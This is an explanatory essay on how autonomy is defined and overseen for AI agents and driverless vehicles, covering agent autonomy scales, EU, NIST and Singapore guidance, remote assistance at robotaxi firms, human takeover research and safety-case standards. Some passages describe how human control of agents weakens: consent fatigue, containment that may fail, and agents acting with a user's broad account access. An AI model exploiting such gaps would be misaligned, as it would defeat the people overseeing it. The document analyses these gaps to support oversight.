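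Mitchell and colleagues also describe a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people found the error by comparing warning systems. They recommend semi-autonomous agents, which leave some control with people. They acknowledge that some researchers want fully autonomous systems to study human intelligence, or expect artificial general intelligence to help with problems such as hunger, but they argue that people should keep some control over artificial general intelligence too.

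The strongest objection to the proposed ban on fully autonomous agents concerns how the proposal defines them. Its table puts any agent that writes and runs new code at the top level of autonomy, which includes ordinary coding agents. The text is narrower and covers only systems that write and run code "beyond predefined constraints" and could override human control. *Defining AI Agents* reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. That may be true under the narrow definition, but it is false under the broad one, because coding agents are already in use. The argument for a ban rests mainly on the loss of human control, so it supports banning the narrow group but is much weaker for a coding agent that its user can stop.

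The danger an agent poses depends on where it works as well as on its level of autonomy. If it can reach only a disposable copy of a program, the most it can do is ruin that copy. Feng and colleagues think that careful development of L5 agents may be justified in such a closed environment, or where the material is so complex that users would introduce errors by stepping in. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are stricter and call full autonomy undesirable unless the agent's effects are wholly contained, its capabilities are limited and it is robustly aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues what people want.

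Mitchell and colleagues also claim to find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy, although they say agents become more helpful with each level. They reviewed research, marketing and news, and sorted the benefits and risks under 14 values. This is a reasonable way to find risks, but it can't show that the risks of full autonomy outweigh the benefits in every use.

They could answer that a closed environment is a predefined constraint, so an agent inside one isn't fully autonomous. They could add that the containment may fail, a worry that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel report among safety researchers. Both answers are good, but with them the conclusion becomes that people shouldn't build agents they can't contain or stop. That is easier to defend than a ban on every agent in the top row of the table, and few sellers of coding agents would disagree with it.

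### What official texts define

The EU's AI Act includes "varying levels of autonomy" in its definition of an AI system, but it doesn't set numbered levels or define full autonomy. Its stricter requirements depend mainly on a system's purpose, so a program that ranks job applicants can be high-risk even if a manager reads every ranking. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems to suit their "level of autonomy", but it provides no scale for measuring that level.

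NIST's documents on agents also don't use numbered levels of autonomy. In February 2026, NIST started its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* to encourage voluntary standards for agents "capable of autonomous actions". Booth and colleagues describe agents as able to make decisions and act "with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals". They want security systems to manage a range from human approval to autonomous action in response to an input, but they name only the two ends of that range. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, part of a project on security controls for AI, separates single agents from groups of agents working together and uses the same phrase about limited supervision for both. NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* now uses "SI agents" where the draft used "AI agents", which affects searches for the current project.

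MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an announcement from Singapore's digital ministry, advises organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, and to define checkpoints that require a person's approval. The current text is version 1.5 of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published in May and updated in June. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a law firm's note, the May update added case studies and advice on systems with several agents, agents from outside suppliers and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much because it has worked well before.

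Australia's guidance for government agencies is an addendum to an existing technical standard. In announcing it, the Digital Transformation Agency, or DTA (2026), described agents as working with "minimal human supervision" but also remaining under the "continuous supervision of authorised human personnel". These descriptions contradict each other if supervision means watching the agent as it works. The DTA may mean that staff should always be able to check on an agent and stop it, even when nobody is watching. An Australian department should settle which kind of supervision is required before it lets an agent work overnight.

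None of these sources (the AI Act, the NIST documents, and the Singaporean and Australian announcements) defines full autonomy, so a vendor who advertises an agent as "fully autonomous under the AI Act" is citing a category that the Act doesn't contain.

### What an agent can do and what it may do

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures capability by "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour, on mostly software tasks.

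A 27-hour horizon refers to how long a task would take a person, not how long the agent runs. It also doesn't show whether anyone lets the agent run unattended. If a company requires approval for each command, its agent can't complete even one command alone, however long the model's horizon. A weak model that sorts incoming email, on the other hand, may run for months with nobody watching. *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative to Advance Secure, Interoperable Adoption* (CDO Magazine, 2026) quotes a statement that agents "can now work autonomously for hours", which likewise describes what they can do, not what they are allowed to do.

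*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses a scale that separates permission from autonomy. An agent may have permission to take part in an action, such as a payment, while a separate level limits how independently it can proceed. At A0 the agent only observes. At A1 it can recommend or propose, at A2 it acts after a person or an equivalent outside check confirms, and at A3 it acts alone within set limits. At A4 it can also pass some of its authority to other agents. The levels resemble Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's, but an agent at A2 must wait for approval, whereas their A.2 requires only that the principal be ready to take control. The paper doesn't present its scale as universal.

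A requirement for human approval can also do little to limit an agent in practice. In NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo warn of "consent fatigue", in which an agent asks for permission so often that its users click "allow" by reflex to keep the work moving.

Requiring a single approval can also make an agent seem less capable than it is. Feng and colleagues note that some AI companies' safety policies treat the ability to complete certain tasks alone, such as earning money, as a risk threshold. An L4 agent that needs one approval along the way would not meet that threshold, although it is about as risky as an L5 agent that needs none. Risk assessors should therefore test what an agent can do when every request for approval is granted.

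### A coding agent, before and after lunch

A developer gives a coding agent a bug report. The agent reads the program, writes a fix and a new test, and runs both. At first it shows the developer each command and waits for a click on "allow". After approving thirty commands, the developer turns approval off and leaves the agent running unattended.

The first arrangement fits L1 better than L4 in Feng's scheme, though neither level fits exactly. The agent can't run any command without the developer's approval, and an L1 agent likewise doesn't carry out its own suggestions until the user approves them. Feng and colleagues' example of low autonomy is an agent that must consult its user before each action. The developer does less of the planning than an L1 user would, and the role of approver suggests L4, but an L4 agent contacts its user only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential.

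With approval turned off, the agent moves to L4 if it still stops to ask for a missing password. It doesn't reach L5, because the developer could come back early and type a correction, which L5 agents don't accept. Feng and colleagues classify an agent by its design, so the developer's absence doesn't raise its level.

In Mitchell's table, the agent is fully autonomous before and after lunch, since it writes and runs new code both times. The narrower definition in the text gives a different answer, and it depends on where the agent is running:

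| Arrangement | Feng and colleagues | Mitchell and colleagues, table | Mitchell and colleagues, text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for each command | L1, with some features of L4 | Fully autonomous | Semi-autonomous |
| Approval off, in a sealed copy of the project | L4 | Fully autonomous | Semi-autonomous |
| Approval off, in the developer's own account | L4 | Fully autonomous | Arguably fully autonomous |

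Feng's levels change when the developer turns approval off, while Mitchell's table makes no such distinction. But Feng's levels give the same L4 to an agent in a sealed copy and to one in the developer's account. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that an agent with a user's local account can impersonate that user and act with broad access, so running without approval in the developer's account is by far the most dangerous of the three arrangements. The level needs a note of the approval setting, what the agent's account can reach, and when someone last checked them, because the developer may change both again the same day.

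## Checking what people still do

An assessor can test a claim that a system needs no people by identifying everyone who supports it and asking what would happen if each of them stopped responding. The system's level of autonomy alone isn't enough to confirm the claim, because a Level 4 taxi has no driver but may have an adviser in an office, a dispatcher at the depot and, during trials, an employee following in another car.

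### A test for each role

The procedure has five steps:

1. List everyone who can affect the system while it runs, including contractors and people in other vehicles. If another program gives approvals, list it too, along with whoever answers for it.
2. Assign each person a role according to what they are able to do, whatever their job title.
3. Pick the worst moment for the system to need that person, and suppose they do nothing for ten seconds, ten minutes or a day.
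4. Suppose instead that they respond promptly and get it wrong.
5. Ask the maker for records of tests in which staff deliberately held back their response.

Ten seconds is about as long as the traffic-jam feature keeps driving after it alerts the driver to take over. Ten minutes covers a dropped connection or a short-staffed office, and a day is longer than anyone's shift. Safety fails if somebody could get hurt or the system could do serious damage. If a taxi waits harmlessly at the kerb, the taxi service has failed but safety has not.

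| Role | Example | Ten seconds | Ten minutes | A day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Driver watching a Level 2 motorway assistant | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Fallback user | Driver whom the traffic-jam feature asks to take over | May fail | Fails, unless the car has stopped somewhere safe | As for ten minutes |
| Remote driver | Employee steering a stranded taxi by video | Fails, unless the taxi stops by itself | Depends on where it stops | As for ten minutes |
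| Remote assistant | Office worker advising the taxi | Holds | Depends on where the taxi waits | As for ten minutes |
| Dispatcher | Employee who sends the taxis out | Holds | Holds | Holds, if the taxis enforce their own limits |
| Approver | Engineer who allows the bridge drone's close approach | Holds | Holds | Holds, but nobody gets the photographs |

If a system becomes unsafe within ten seconds without human help, it needs a person during operation and the claim that it is fully autonomous is false. If it becomes unsafe only after ten minutes, a person doesn't have to watch it but does have to be reachable.

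Small design choices can change an entry. The approver's ten-minute entry would probably become a failure if the drone treated silence as approval. The dispatcher's row depends on whether the cars or the dispatcher enforce the snow rule. SAE International expects Level 3 and 4 features to monitor their own operating limits and not operate outside them. If the taxi company instead relies on a dispatcher to watch the forecast and call the cars in, the dispatcher's work is part of the safety system.

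### Advice or driving

J3016 defines remote assistance as information or advice that a person elsewhere gives a driverless vehicle in response to an event, to help it continue its trip. The automated driving system (ADS) still does all the driving. In one example, a car stops for an object in its lane, and an assistant looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. The assistant may also supply a new path around roadworks, as long as the ADS drives it.

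Remote driving means performing part or all of the driving task, or the fallback, in real time. A person can do this without touching the steering or brake controls. In J3016's example, a Level 2 parking feature moves the car while its owner holds down a button on the key fob. The owner watches for people and animals in the way, which is part of driving, and releases the button if a dog runs out. The owner would still be a "remote" driver if they did this from the back seat.

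The useful question, then, is who checks that the way is clear while the vehicle is moving. Job titles are a poor guide to this, as company letters from early 2026 show. The letters replied to Senator Edward Markey, who had asked seven American developers of automated vehicles about their remote staff. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that the remote staff of Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, can only advise. If they don't respond, the truck should do something safe by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. This is the right kind of answer to the ten-second question, but it is a design requirement, given without test results.

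Tesla's letter describes "remote assistance operators" who can, as a last resort, take direct control of a car and drive it at up to 10 mph. Under J3016, this is remote driving. It doesn't by itself lower the taxi's level, because J3016 includes an example of a Level 4 delivery vehicle that parks itself after a fault and then returns to its yard under a remote driver. Tesla wrote that direct control can begin only when the car is stationary, which matches the example if the car has already reached a safe place on its own.

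Waymo's case is harder to classify. The company wrote that it doesn't use remote driving, but its letter describes a tool for moving a car that has stopped in a lane of a fast road. A specially trained employee can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is on the shoulder. If the ADS checks for obstacles during the move, this is arguably assistance. If the employee does, it looks a lot like using the key fob. Waymo had never used the tool outside training, so the question matters little in practice, but an assessor should still ask it.

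Outside auditors can check whether the work of remote staff counts as assistance or driving. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD did this in an audit of Waymo's remote operation, which included a visit of several days to one of Waymo's centres. Waymo reported that the audit confirmed its practices followed the industry's guidance on remote assistance.

The letters also describe a role that J3016 doesn't list separately. May Mobility's staff can approve driving choices that the vehicle proposes outside its pre-approved behaviour, so they are approvers as well as assistants. Zoox wrote that its staff monitor the fleet but are not "in the loop" until a car requests help. *Automated Driving Roles* distinguishes a remote monitor, who observes, from a remote assistant. An assessor would want to know what Zoox's staff should do if they notice a problem before the car detects it.

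### When the car stops and when the answer is wrong

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on the companies' replies, argues that a car relies on the people at the other end of its connection if it is designed to pull over when that connection drops. Such a car does need them to finish the trip, but whether it needs them for safety depends on where it stops. Blocking the exit of a fire station for ten minutes could lead to someone's death, while stopping on a wide shoulder for that long would only be a nuisance.

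The report also raises concerns about delay. The companies' average one-way delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and the report cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 30 mph, a car travels about four metres in that time. This is a serious problem for someone braking the car from an office, but much less of one if the car has already stopped to request help. According to the report, nobody has established how long a delay would be dangerous for remote assistance.

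Its best evidence is a case investigated by the National Transportation Safety Board, which looks into American transport accidents. The board said a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. Waymo had written that its cars can reject advice, and the other companies gave similar assurances, but this car did not reject the incorrect information.

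The test of silence alone would have missed this, because a car that got no answer would probably have kept waiting or worked out the situation by itself. The fourth step is needed because an assistant whose silence is harmless can still cause an accident by giving wrong advice, unless the vehicle checks that advice against its own sensor data.

All seven companies refused to tell the senator how often their remote staff help. Waymo argued that the raw number of requests isn't material, because the car resolves the vast majority before anyone replies. That's a fair point about requests, but each answer that a car acts on is a chance to repeat the school bus mistake. A count of those answers, with the share that were wrong, would be more useful than a count of requests.

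### How many cars for each person

Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February, about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any given time. They supported a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides a week.

Waymo's 3,000 cars and 70 agents work out to about 43 cars per agent, but the fleet includes cars that are charging or parked. Waymo withheld its actual ratio as confidential. Seventy agents working around the clock total 11,760 hours a week. Assuming the cars average 20 mph, they spend 200,000 hours driving four million miles a week, so there are roughly 17 moving cars for each agent.

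One person couldn't be ready to brake any of 17 taxis at once, so the figures support Waymo's statement that agents don't continuously watch the cars. They are much weaker evidence of how often the cars get help. The agents' time comes to about 106 seconds per ride, which is enough for three 30-second answers on every trip, but the same staffing is also consistent with taxis that hardly ever need advice.

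Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, shows how much a staffing ratio depends on which workers are counted. In November 2023, after California had suspended the company's driverless permits, the *New York Times* reported that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers per vehicle and that workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise replied that it had roughly one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, and that the cars got remote help 2 to 4 percent of the time. Both ratios could be true, because the first counted a much larger group of staff. By Cruise's figures, an assistant would have been busy for between 30 and 80 percent of a shift.

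### Tesla's safety monitors

In March 2026 Tesla told Senator Markey that it had operated "a fully autonomous rideshare service" in Austin since June 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026) reported that the service relied on human supervisors in the front seats for its first seven months. They sat on the passenger side, according to the trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International.

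J3016 would allow Tesla to call such a car a Level 4 prototype if the finished product is meant to work without the monitor. But Tesla was describing a service that was already carrying passengers, with a monitor in the car to supervise it. Keeping monitors for seven months means that Tesla wasn't yet willing to test the cars without them while carrying the public. It doesn't prove that the cars would have crashed without them, and an assessor would need to know how often the monitors stepped in.

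In January 2026 Tesla began adding a few cars without safety monitors to its Austin robotaxi fleet. The Drive's *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin Without Safety Monitors* (2026) reported that other cars, with monitors inside, were following them. If the people in the following cars could stop the taxi, they had the same role as before, though from a worse position. If they could only watch and report, the taxi was driving unsupervised in the narrow sense.

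By August the situation had changed. Engadget's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026) reported that a crowdsourced tracker had logged 170 Austin rides in two weeks, in 54 different cars, and that none had a monitor on board. This is good evidence, independent of Tesla, about whether monitors ride in the cars. It is weaker evidence about whether staff supervise remotely, because passengers can't see whether someone is watching by video.

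### Whether people can do the job

If the test shows that a system does need somebody, the next step is to check whether an ordinary person can do what the design requires.

Fallback users have been studied the most. In 2019 Zhang, de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies of drivers taking over from automation, most of them in simulators. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from under one second to almost 20 seconds. Drivers were slower when holding a phone or other device, and faster when the situation was urgent or they had already practised a takeover.

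An average takeover time doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take, and they matter most for safety. In a simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when asked to in a non-emergency. Ten seconds would have been plenty for some of them and far too short for others, though the slower drivers might have hurried to avoid a crash. These times also measure only when a driver takes control, which can happen before the driver understands what is happening on the road.

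Supervisors, by contrast, must notice trouble without an alert. Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s, which grew out of work on radar operators, showed that people get worse at spotting rare signals the longer they keep watch. Greenlee and colleagues (2018) found the same in automated driving. Their 22 participants watched for hazards in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes. As the drive went on, they detected fewer hazards and reacted more slowly to those they did detect.

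Drivers can also watch the road and still fail to intervene. In 2018 Victor and colleagues reported on 76 drivers who supervised a highly reliable automated car on a test track. Near the end, the car failed to react to an obstacle in its path, and 21 drivers hit it even though they were looking at it. Instructions about the system's limits and reminders to pay attention kept drivers' eyes on the road but didn't prevent these crashes. The drivers who crashed had apparently come to expect that the car would deal with the obstacle.

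This is a problem for any design that relies on a person to catch the rare mistakes of a very good system. Remote assistants don't have to monitor a car for long periods, because it calls them when it needs help. But they have to make sense of an unfamiliar street within seconds, and none of the studies above tested that.

Evidence about people who approve an AI agent's actions is newer and more limited. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use an agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying credit card bills. The experiment varied whether participants could change the agent's plan and whether they took part in carrying it out. People easily trusted plans that looked plausible but were wrong. Taking part in carrying out the plan was more useful, particularly when the plan was already good.

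Usage records suggest that many people soon stop approving each action. In early 2026 Anthropic reported that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without asking for approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they were still supervising it, but they had moved from approving each action to watching for trouble. The driving studies suggest that this is the harder job. These figures come from the agent's maker and record only what users chose to do, so we can't tell from them which method catches more mistakes.

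### What Article 14 requires

*Article 14*, the European Commission's official text of the EU AI Act's rule on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The people responsible must be able to understand a system's limits, monitor it, and interpret, disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

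These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and the amount of oversight depends on the risks, the context and the system's level of autonomy. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision or to watch continuously. The main exception is identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical features, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. There are exemptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where this double check is disproportionate under the law.

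A high-risk system could therefore run for hours with nobody watching and still comply, if that level of oversight suited its risks. It would be very hard to argue that a system nobody could stop complies.

The article also says that overseers must be enabled to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is useful but may not be enough, since the drivers in Victor's study had also been told about their car's limits. A warning in the manual meets only the easiest part of the requirement. A provider could plant errors in a trial to test whether its overseers catch them.

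Article 14 doesn't apply yet. Under an amending regulation of July 2026, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as ranking job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I. A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting Article 14, as long as the design doesn't change significantly.

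Article 14 will not apply directly to many of the machines people call autonomous. The amendment moved machinery into a group of products, already including road vehicles, whose own sector laws are to contain matching requirements. The Commission has to write these into the machinery regulation, and they should apply by 2 August 2028. If a maker of farm robots claims in December 2026 to be "Article 14 compliant", it is claiming to meet a rule that isn't in force and won't apply directly to its product.

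### Handing over control

Article 14 requires that people be able to intervene, but it doesn't describe how control should pass to them. ISO/IEC's voluntary technical specification TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), provides a framework for that. It covers whether a controller can observe the system's state, how the system moves from one state to another, how control is transferred and what resources that takes, and how to handle uncertainty during the transfer.

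In the specification's terms, a transfer happens when one controller disengages, giving up the points at which it can act on the system, and another engages and takes them over. The danger is that these steps are mistimed. If the traffic-jam feature disengages before the driver takes over, nobody is driving, and if both act at once, they may work against each other.

The maker should be able to tell an assessor what the person sees before taking over, how long the transfer takes, what state the system is in meanwhile, and what happens if the person starts to take over and then stops. For the traffic-jam feature, the last case might be a driver who grabs the wheel, lets go and slumps in the seat. For a coding agent moving customer records, it might be a developer who regains control by pressing stop halfway through, but then has the hard task of finding out which records have moved.

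### People in the workshop and the boardroom

Every system depends on people to design it, repair it and decide where to use it, so someone could object that checking what people still do is futile. The Defense Science Board made a related point, that people supervise all autonomous systems to some degree.

An elevator runs without an operator, even though someone has to inspect its cables. Saying that a system needs nobody is informative only if the claim specifies a period and a job. For a driverless taxi, the period might run from when it leaves the depot until it returns. The taxi depends on people during operation if someone has to act within that period to keep people safe. Charging the battery, mending the brakes and choosing the city are maintenance and management, which can wait until the car is off the road.

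Maintenance can still become a safety role. If the taxi can leave the depot with a camera too dirty to detect cyclists properly, its safety depends on the cleaner, and the maker should say so. A missed cleaning only loses the company some fares if a dirty camera keeps the taxi in the depot.

The label "fleet operations" doesn't settle whether a job is management or part of the driver's job. In J3016, the term includes repairs and dispatching, but also managing emergencies and dealing with the police. Waymo has a special team for the last two, which responds to collisions, talks to riders and arranges towing. A company could call that management, but a passenger in a crashed taxi needs help immediately. In an ordinary taxi the driver would have called the ambulance, so somebody still has to do that part of the driver's job.

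## Showing that a system is safe without a supervisor

Car engineers have long relied on the driver to prevent some accidents. ISO 26262, the standard on faults in vehicle electronics, rates a hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could control it. If most drivers could avoid harm by braking, the maker can do less to prevent the fault. The maker of a driverless taxi can't use this allowance, even if remote staff are available to respond when the car calls them.

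The maker therefore has to show that the taxi detects and handles its own faults. The maker also has to cover the unwritten judgements that drivers used to make. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) gives operating limits as an example. A safety argument for an aircraft could rely on the pilot to avoid extreme weather. A taxi has to stay in the depot when it is snowing, and respond safely if snow starts during a trip.

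### UL 4600

UL 4600, first published in 2020, is the best-known standard for this situation. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) announced the third edition, which added trucks. Standards catalogues still listed that edition as current in June 2026.

According to the scope of UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), operation "is assumed to occur without human supervision". A passenger may choose the destination, and the maker may rely on people to maintain the car, but not to drive it or watch it drive. The standard doesn't cover human drivers' vigilance, so for the Level 3 traffic-jam feature it would cover whether the car hands over control properly, but not whether the driver is fit to take it. A maker therefore can't rely on UL 4600 alone to show that such a feature is safe.

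The standard applies to an "item", which can include more than the vehicle, such as a map service if the taxi's safety depends on it. UL also intends the standard for mining and farm machines and light drones. But the first edition's checklists were written for light road vehicles, so makers of other machines have to fill in more of the lists themselves.

UL 4600 requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Each claim in the safety case needs an argument explaining why the evidence supports it. For example, a developer might claim that its autonomous taxi can drive through a city's tunnels, and offer as evidence that the taxi has driven through 500 tunnels. The developer must also argue that those 500 resemble the tunnels in the city.

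The standard supplies long lists of prompts, which are topics the safety case has to consider, to stop makers from overlooking things. Some are mandatory and others are recommended. One highly recommended prompt is to add up the risks from all hazards. Koopman and Widen explain that carmakers usually check each hazard separately and call the vehicle safe if every one is tolerable. If a taxi had 300 hazards that each killed one person in 10 billion miles, each would look negligible, but together they would kill three people per 100 million miles, nearly three times the rate on American roads. UL warns that the lists are not exhaustive and that meeting the requirements may not be enough.

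UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, which attach a measurement and a limit to a claim in the safety case so that the company finds out when the claim stops being true. If one claim is that the taxi rarely fails to predict what cyclists will do, an indicator might count how many times the taxi brakes hard for cyclists per thousand miles. When the count passes the limit, engineers have to fix the taxi or revise the argument, even if nobody has been hurt.

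Both the maker and an independent assessor assess the safety case. The assessor's approval gives only limited assurance because, according to UL, the standard has no pass/fail criteria for safety and sets no acceptable level of risk. It also has no benchmark for road tests of prototypes and no ethical rules for deciding when to release a product. The standard requires a security plan but leaves the details to other documents.

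In UL 4600, a system is "safe" if its risk is acceptable as defined in its safety case, so two taxi companies could both conform while accepting very different risks. This flexibility is defensible in a standard that covers both farm robots and city taxis, but a buyer who hears that a product "meets UL 4600" should ask how much risk the maker accepted and why.

### A safety case for one claim

Makers can base a safety argument on an existing structure. The University of York publishes argument patterns for autonomous systems that engineers can adapt, and Wagner and Carlan (2024) describe frameworks that combine a template with guidance on building the safety case.

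Suppose the taxi company claims that its car stops safely after any one sensor fails. It might argue that the claim holds if four smaller claims do:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Indicator in service |
|---|---|---|
| The taxi notices the failure within half a second | 3,000 tests in which engineers cut a sensor's power at random moments | Failures that a mechanic finds before the software does |
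| The other sensors see well enough to finish the stop | Track and simulator stops with each sensor off in turn, in rain and at night | Closest distance to another road user during real stops |
| The taxi stops where it endangers nobody | A map review, and a rule against stopping on crossings, rail tracks or fire-station exits | Share of stops that end in a traffic lane |
| One cause can't disable several sensors | Wiring diagrams and power-supply tests | Times that two sensors fail within a minute |

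This structure can greatly reduce the driving required. If the taxi notices all 3,000 failures, a standard rule of thumb implies with 95 percent confidence that it would miss fewer than about 3 in 3,000, or 0.1 percent. If a sensor fails once in 100,000 miles, the taxi should miss at most one failure in 100 million miles. Showing the same thing by driving alone would take about 300 million miles without a missed failure.

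The saving depends on how well the tests resemble real failures. When engineers cut a sensor's power, its signal disappears, which is easy to notice. But a camera with mud on its lens still sends pictures, and a radar knocked in a car park still reports distances, but places objects slightly to one side of where they are. The 3,000 tests provide no evidence about either fault, so the first claim is much broader than the evidence for it.

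The fourth claim could fail too. The sensors may have separate wiring but share a pump that sprays their lenses, and if the pump breaks on a salty winter road, salt covers all the lenses within minutes. A wiring diagram wouldn't show this problem, and although the indicator might, it would do so only after a taxi's sensors had failed.

A safety case can also lack a claim that it needs. In San Francisco in 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked hard but hit her. It stopped, lost track of her and then pulled over to the side of the road, dragging her underneath. Pulling over is usually the safe thing to do, and the place where the car ended up would probably be acceptable under the taxi company's table. But the table does not require the car to check that nobody is underneath before it moves. Koopman and Widen report that Cruise tried to present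 the crash as an unforeseeable freak event. They were not persuaded, because the car had just struck a person and then moved without locating her.

### Widening the meaning of "safe"

Koopman and Widen think the standards' definitions encourage such gaps. ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk but covers only harm to people from malfunctions. A companion standard, ISO 21448, adds harm from equipment that works as designed but isn't good enough, such as a camera that can't see through fog. Both focus on how the vehicle itself behaves, and above all on crashes.

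Robotaxis in San Francisco also caused trouble without crashing. The city's fire department eventually reported 74 incidents in which they interfered with its work, often by stopping in the way. The cars were avoiding a collision, so by a narrow definition they were behaving safely, but blocking a fire engine delays its arrival. No incident was definitively shown to have harmed anyone.

The paper proposes defining safety as meeting a set of constraints, of which low total risk is only one. For example, a hypothetical technology that halved total road deaths but doubled pedestrian deaths would pass a test of total deaths but fail a constraint against shifting risk onto pedestrians. The paper also drops the phrase "in a given environment" from the definition of a safety case, because a driverless car has to behave acceptably even in environments it wasn't designed for.

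This arguably asks too much of engineers. One safety problem in the paper is that robotaxis may draw passengers away from buses and trains, which are safer than cars, and engineers can't fix that by changing the software. Koopman and Widen accept that designers can't assess every effect on society in advance, and suggest addressing some of them with rules for the car, such as leaving the traffic lane when a fire engine approaches with its siren on. An assessor can test a rule like that. The effect on buses is better left to the city, which can limit the number of taxis.

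### What the UN rules and ISO/TS 5083 add

UN Regulation 185 and its global counterpart would turn some of these ideas into legal requirements, although neither is binding yet. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told a UN session in March 2026 that the rules rely more on a company's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

The safety management system is the company's process for finding and controlling risks, from design until the last car is off the road. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the January draft, reports that this system needs regular independent audits, both internal and external. UL 4600 mainly covers the product and what supports it. Auditing the company is useful because the same people will produce later software updates, and the authority can't repeat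 every test for each one.

The manufacturer has to test in simulation, on a track and on real roads, because each method covers a weakness of the others. A simulator can repeat a scene of a child running into the road ten thousand times, but the results are unreliable if the simulated brakes work better than real ones. The rules require the manufacturer to show that its simulator is credible, for instance by repeating some of the simulated stops on a track. Authorities can ask for demonstrations or run their own tests.

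The safety case goes to a type approval authority under Regulation 185, or to an assessor the country designates under the global regulation, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Once the cars are on the road, the manufacturer must monitor them and report serious events. The cars must also record safety-related data so investigators can work out what the system was doing.

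The UN rules set a level of safety, which UL 4600 does not. The system must be free from unreasonable risk and perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". That is a higher standard than average human driving, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or texting.

ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification from 2025, is voluntary like UL 4600 but closer to an engineering manual. It covers the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems, mainly at Levels 3 and 4, so it is more useful than UL 4600 to the maker of the traffic-jam feature. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, an SAE paper, treats the two as complementary, with UL 4600 supplying the argument and ISO/TS 5083 supplying much of the engineering work that produces the evidence.

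### Objections from the American consultation

In January 2026 NHTSA asked the public to comment on the draft global regulation. Carmakers wanted the United States to vote for it but disliked many of its details. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents them, objected that nobody has defined how well a competent and careful driver drives, so no manufacturer can measure whether its system does as well. American safety standards have to be objective because manufacturers certify their own vehicles against them.

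Consumer Reports agreed that the comparison needs objective criteria. The Alliance suggested relying on the absence of unreasonable risk instead for the time being, but that is no easier to measure, because ISO 26262 defines unreasonable risk by "valid societal moral concepts". Comparing a system with a careful driver at least gives people something to picture when they argue about a particular crash.

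To address the problem, the British delegation proposed in May that each manufacturer explain how it determined and applied the benchmark, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). A manufacturer might build a mathematical model of a careful driver and compare its reactions with the car's, or list what careful drivers do and check that the car does the same. Others could then inspect the comparison, but two manufacturers could still choose different drivers as the benchmark.

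The Alliance also said that requiring the system's driving to "not cause collisions" was unachievable, because sensors can be blocked, road users are unpredictable and vehicles can't stop instantly. The draft partly addresses this by forbidding the system only from causing collisions, not from being in them, and by separately requiring it to reduce the severity of those it can't avoid. Lawyers could still dispute what caused a crash.

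Another complaint was that a safety case must cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations, but the draft doesn't say how many are enough. The Alliance feared an "infinite test space". This is a weakness in the draft, because an authority could always think of one more situation, and almost anything looks foreseeable after an accident.

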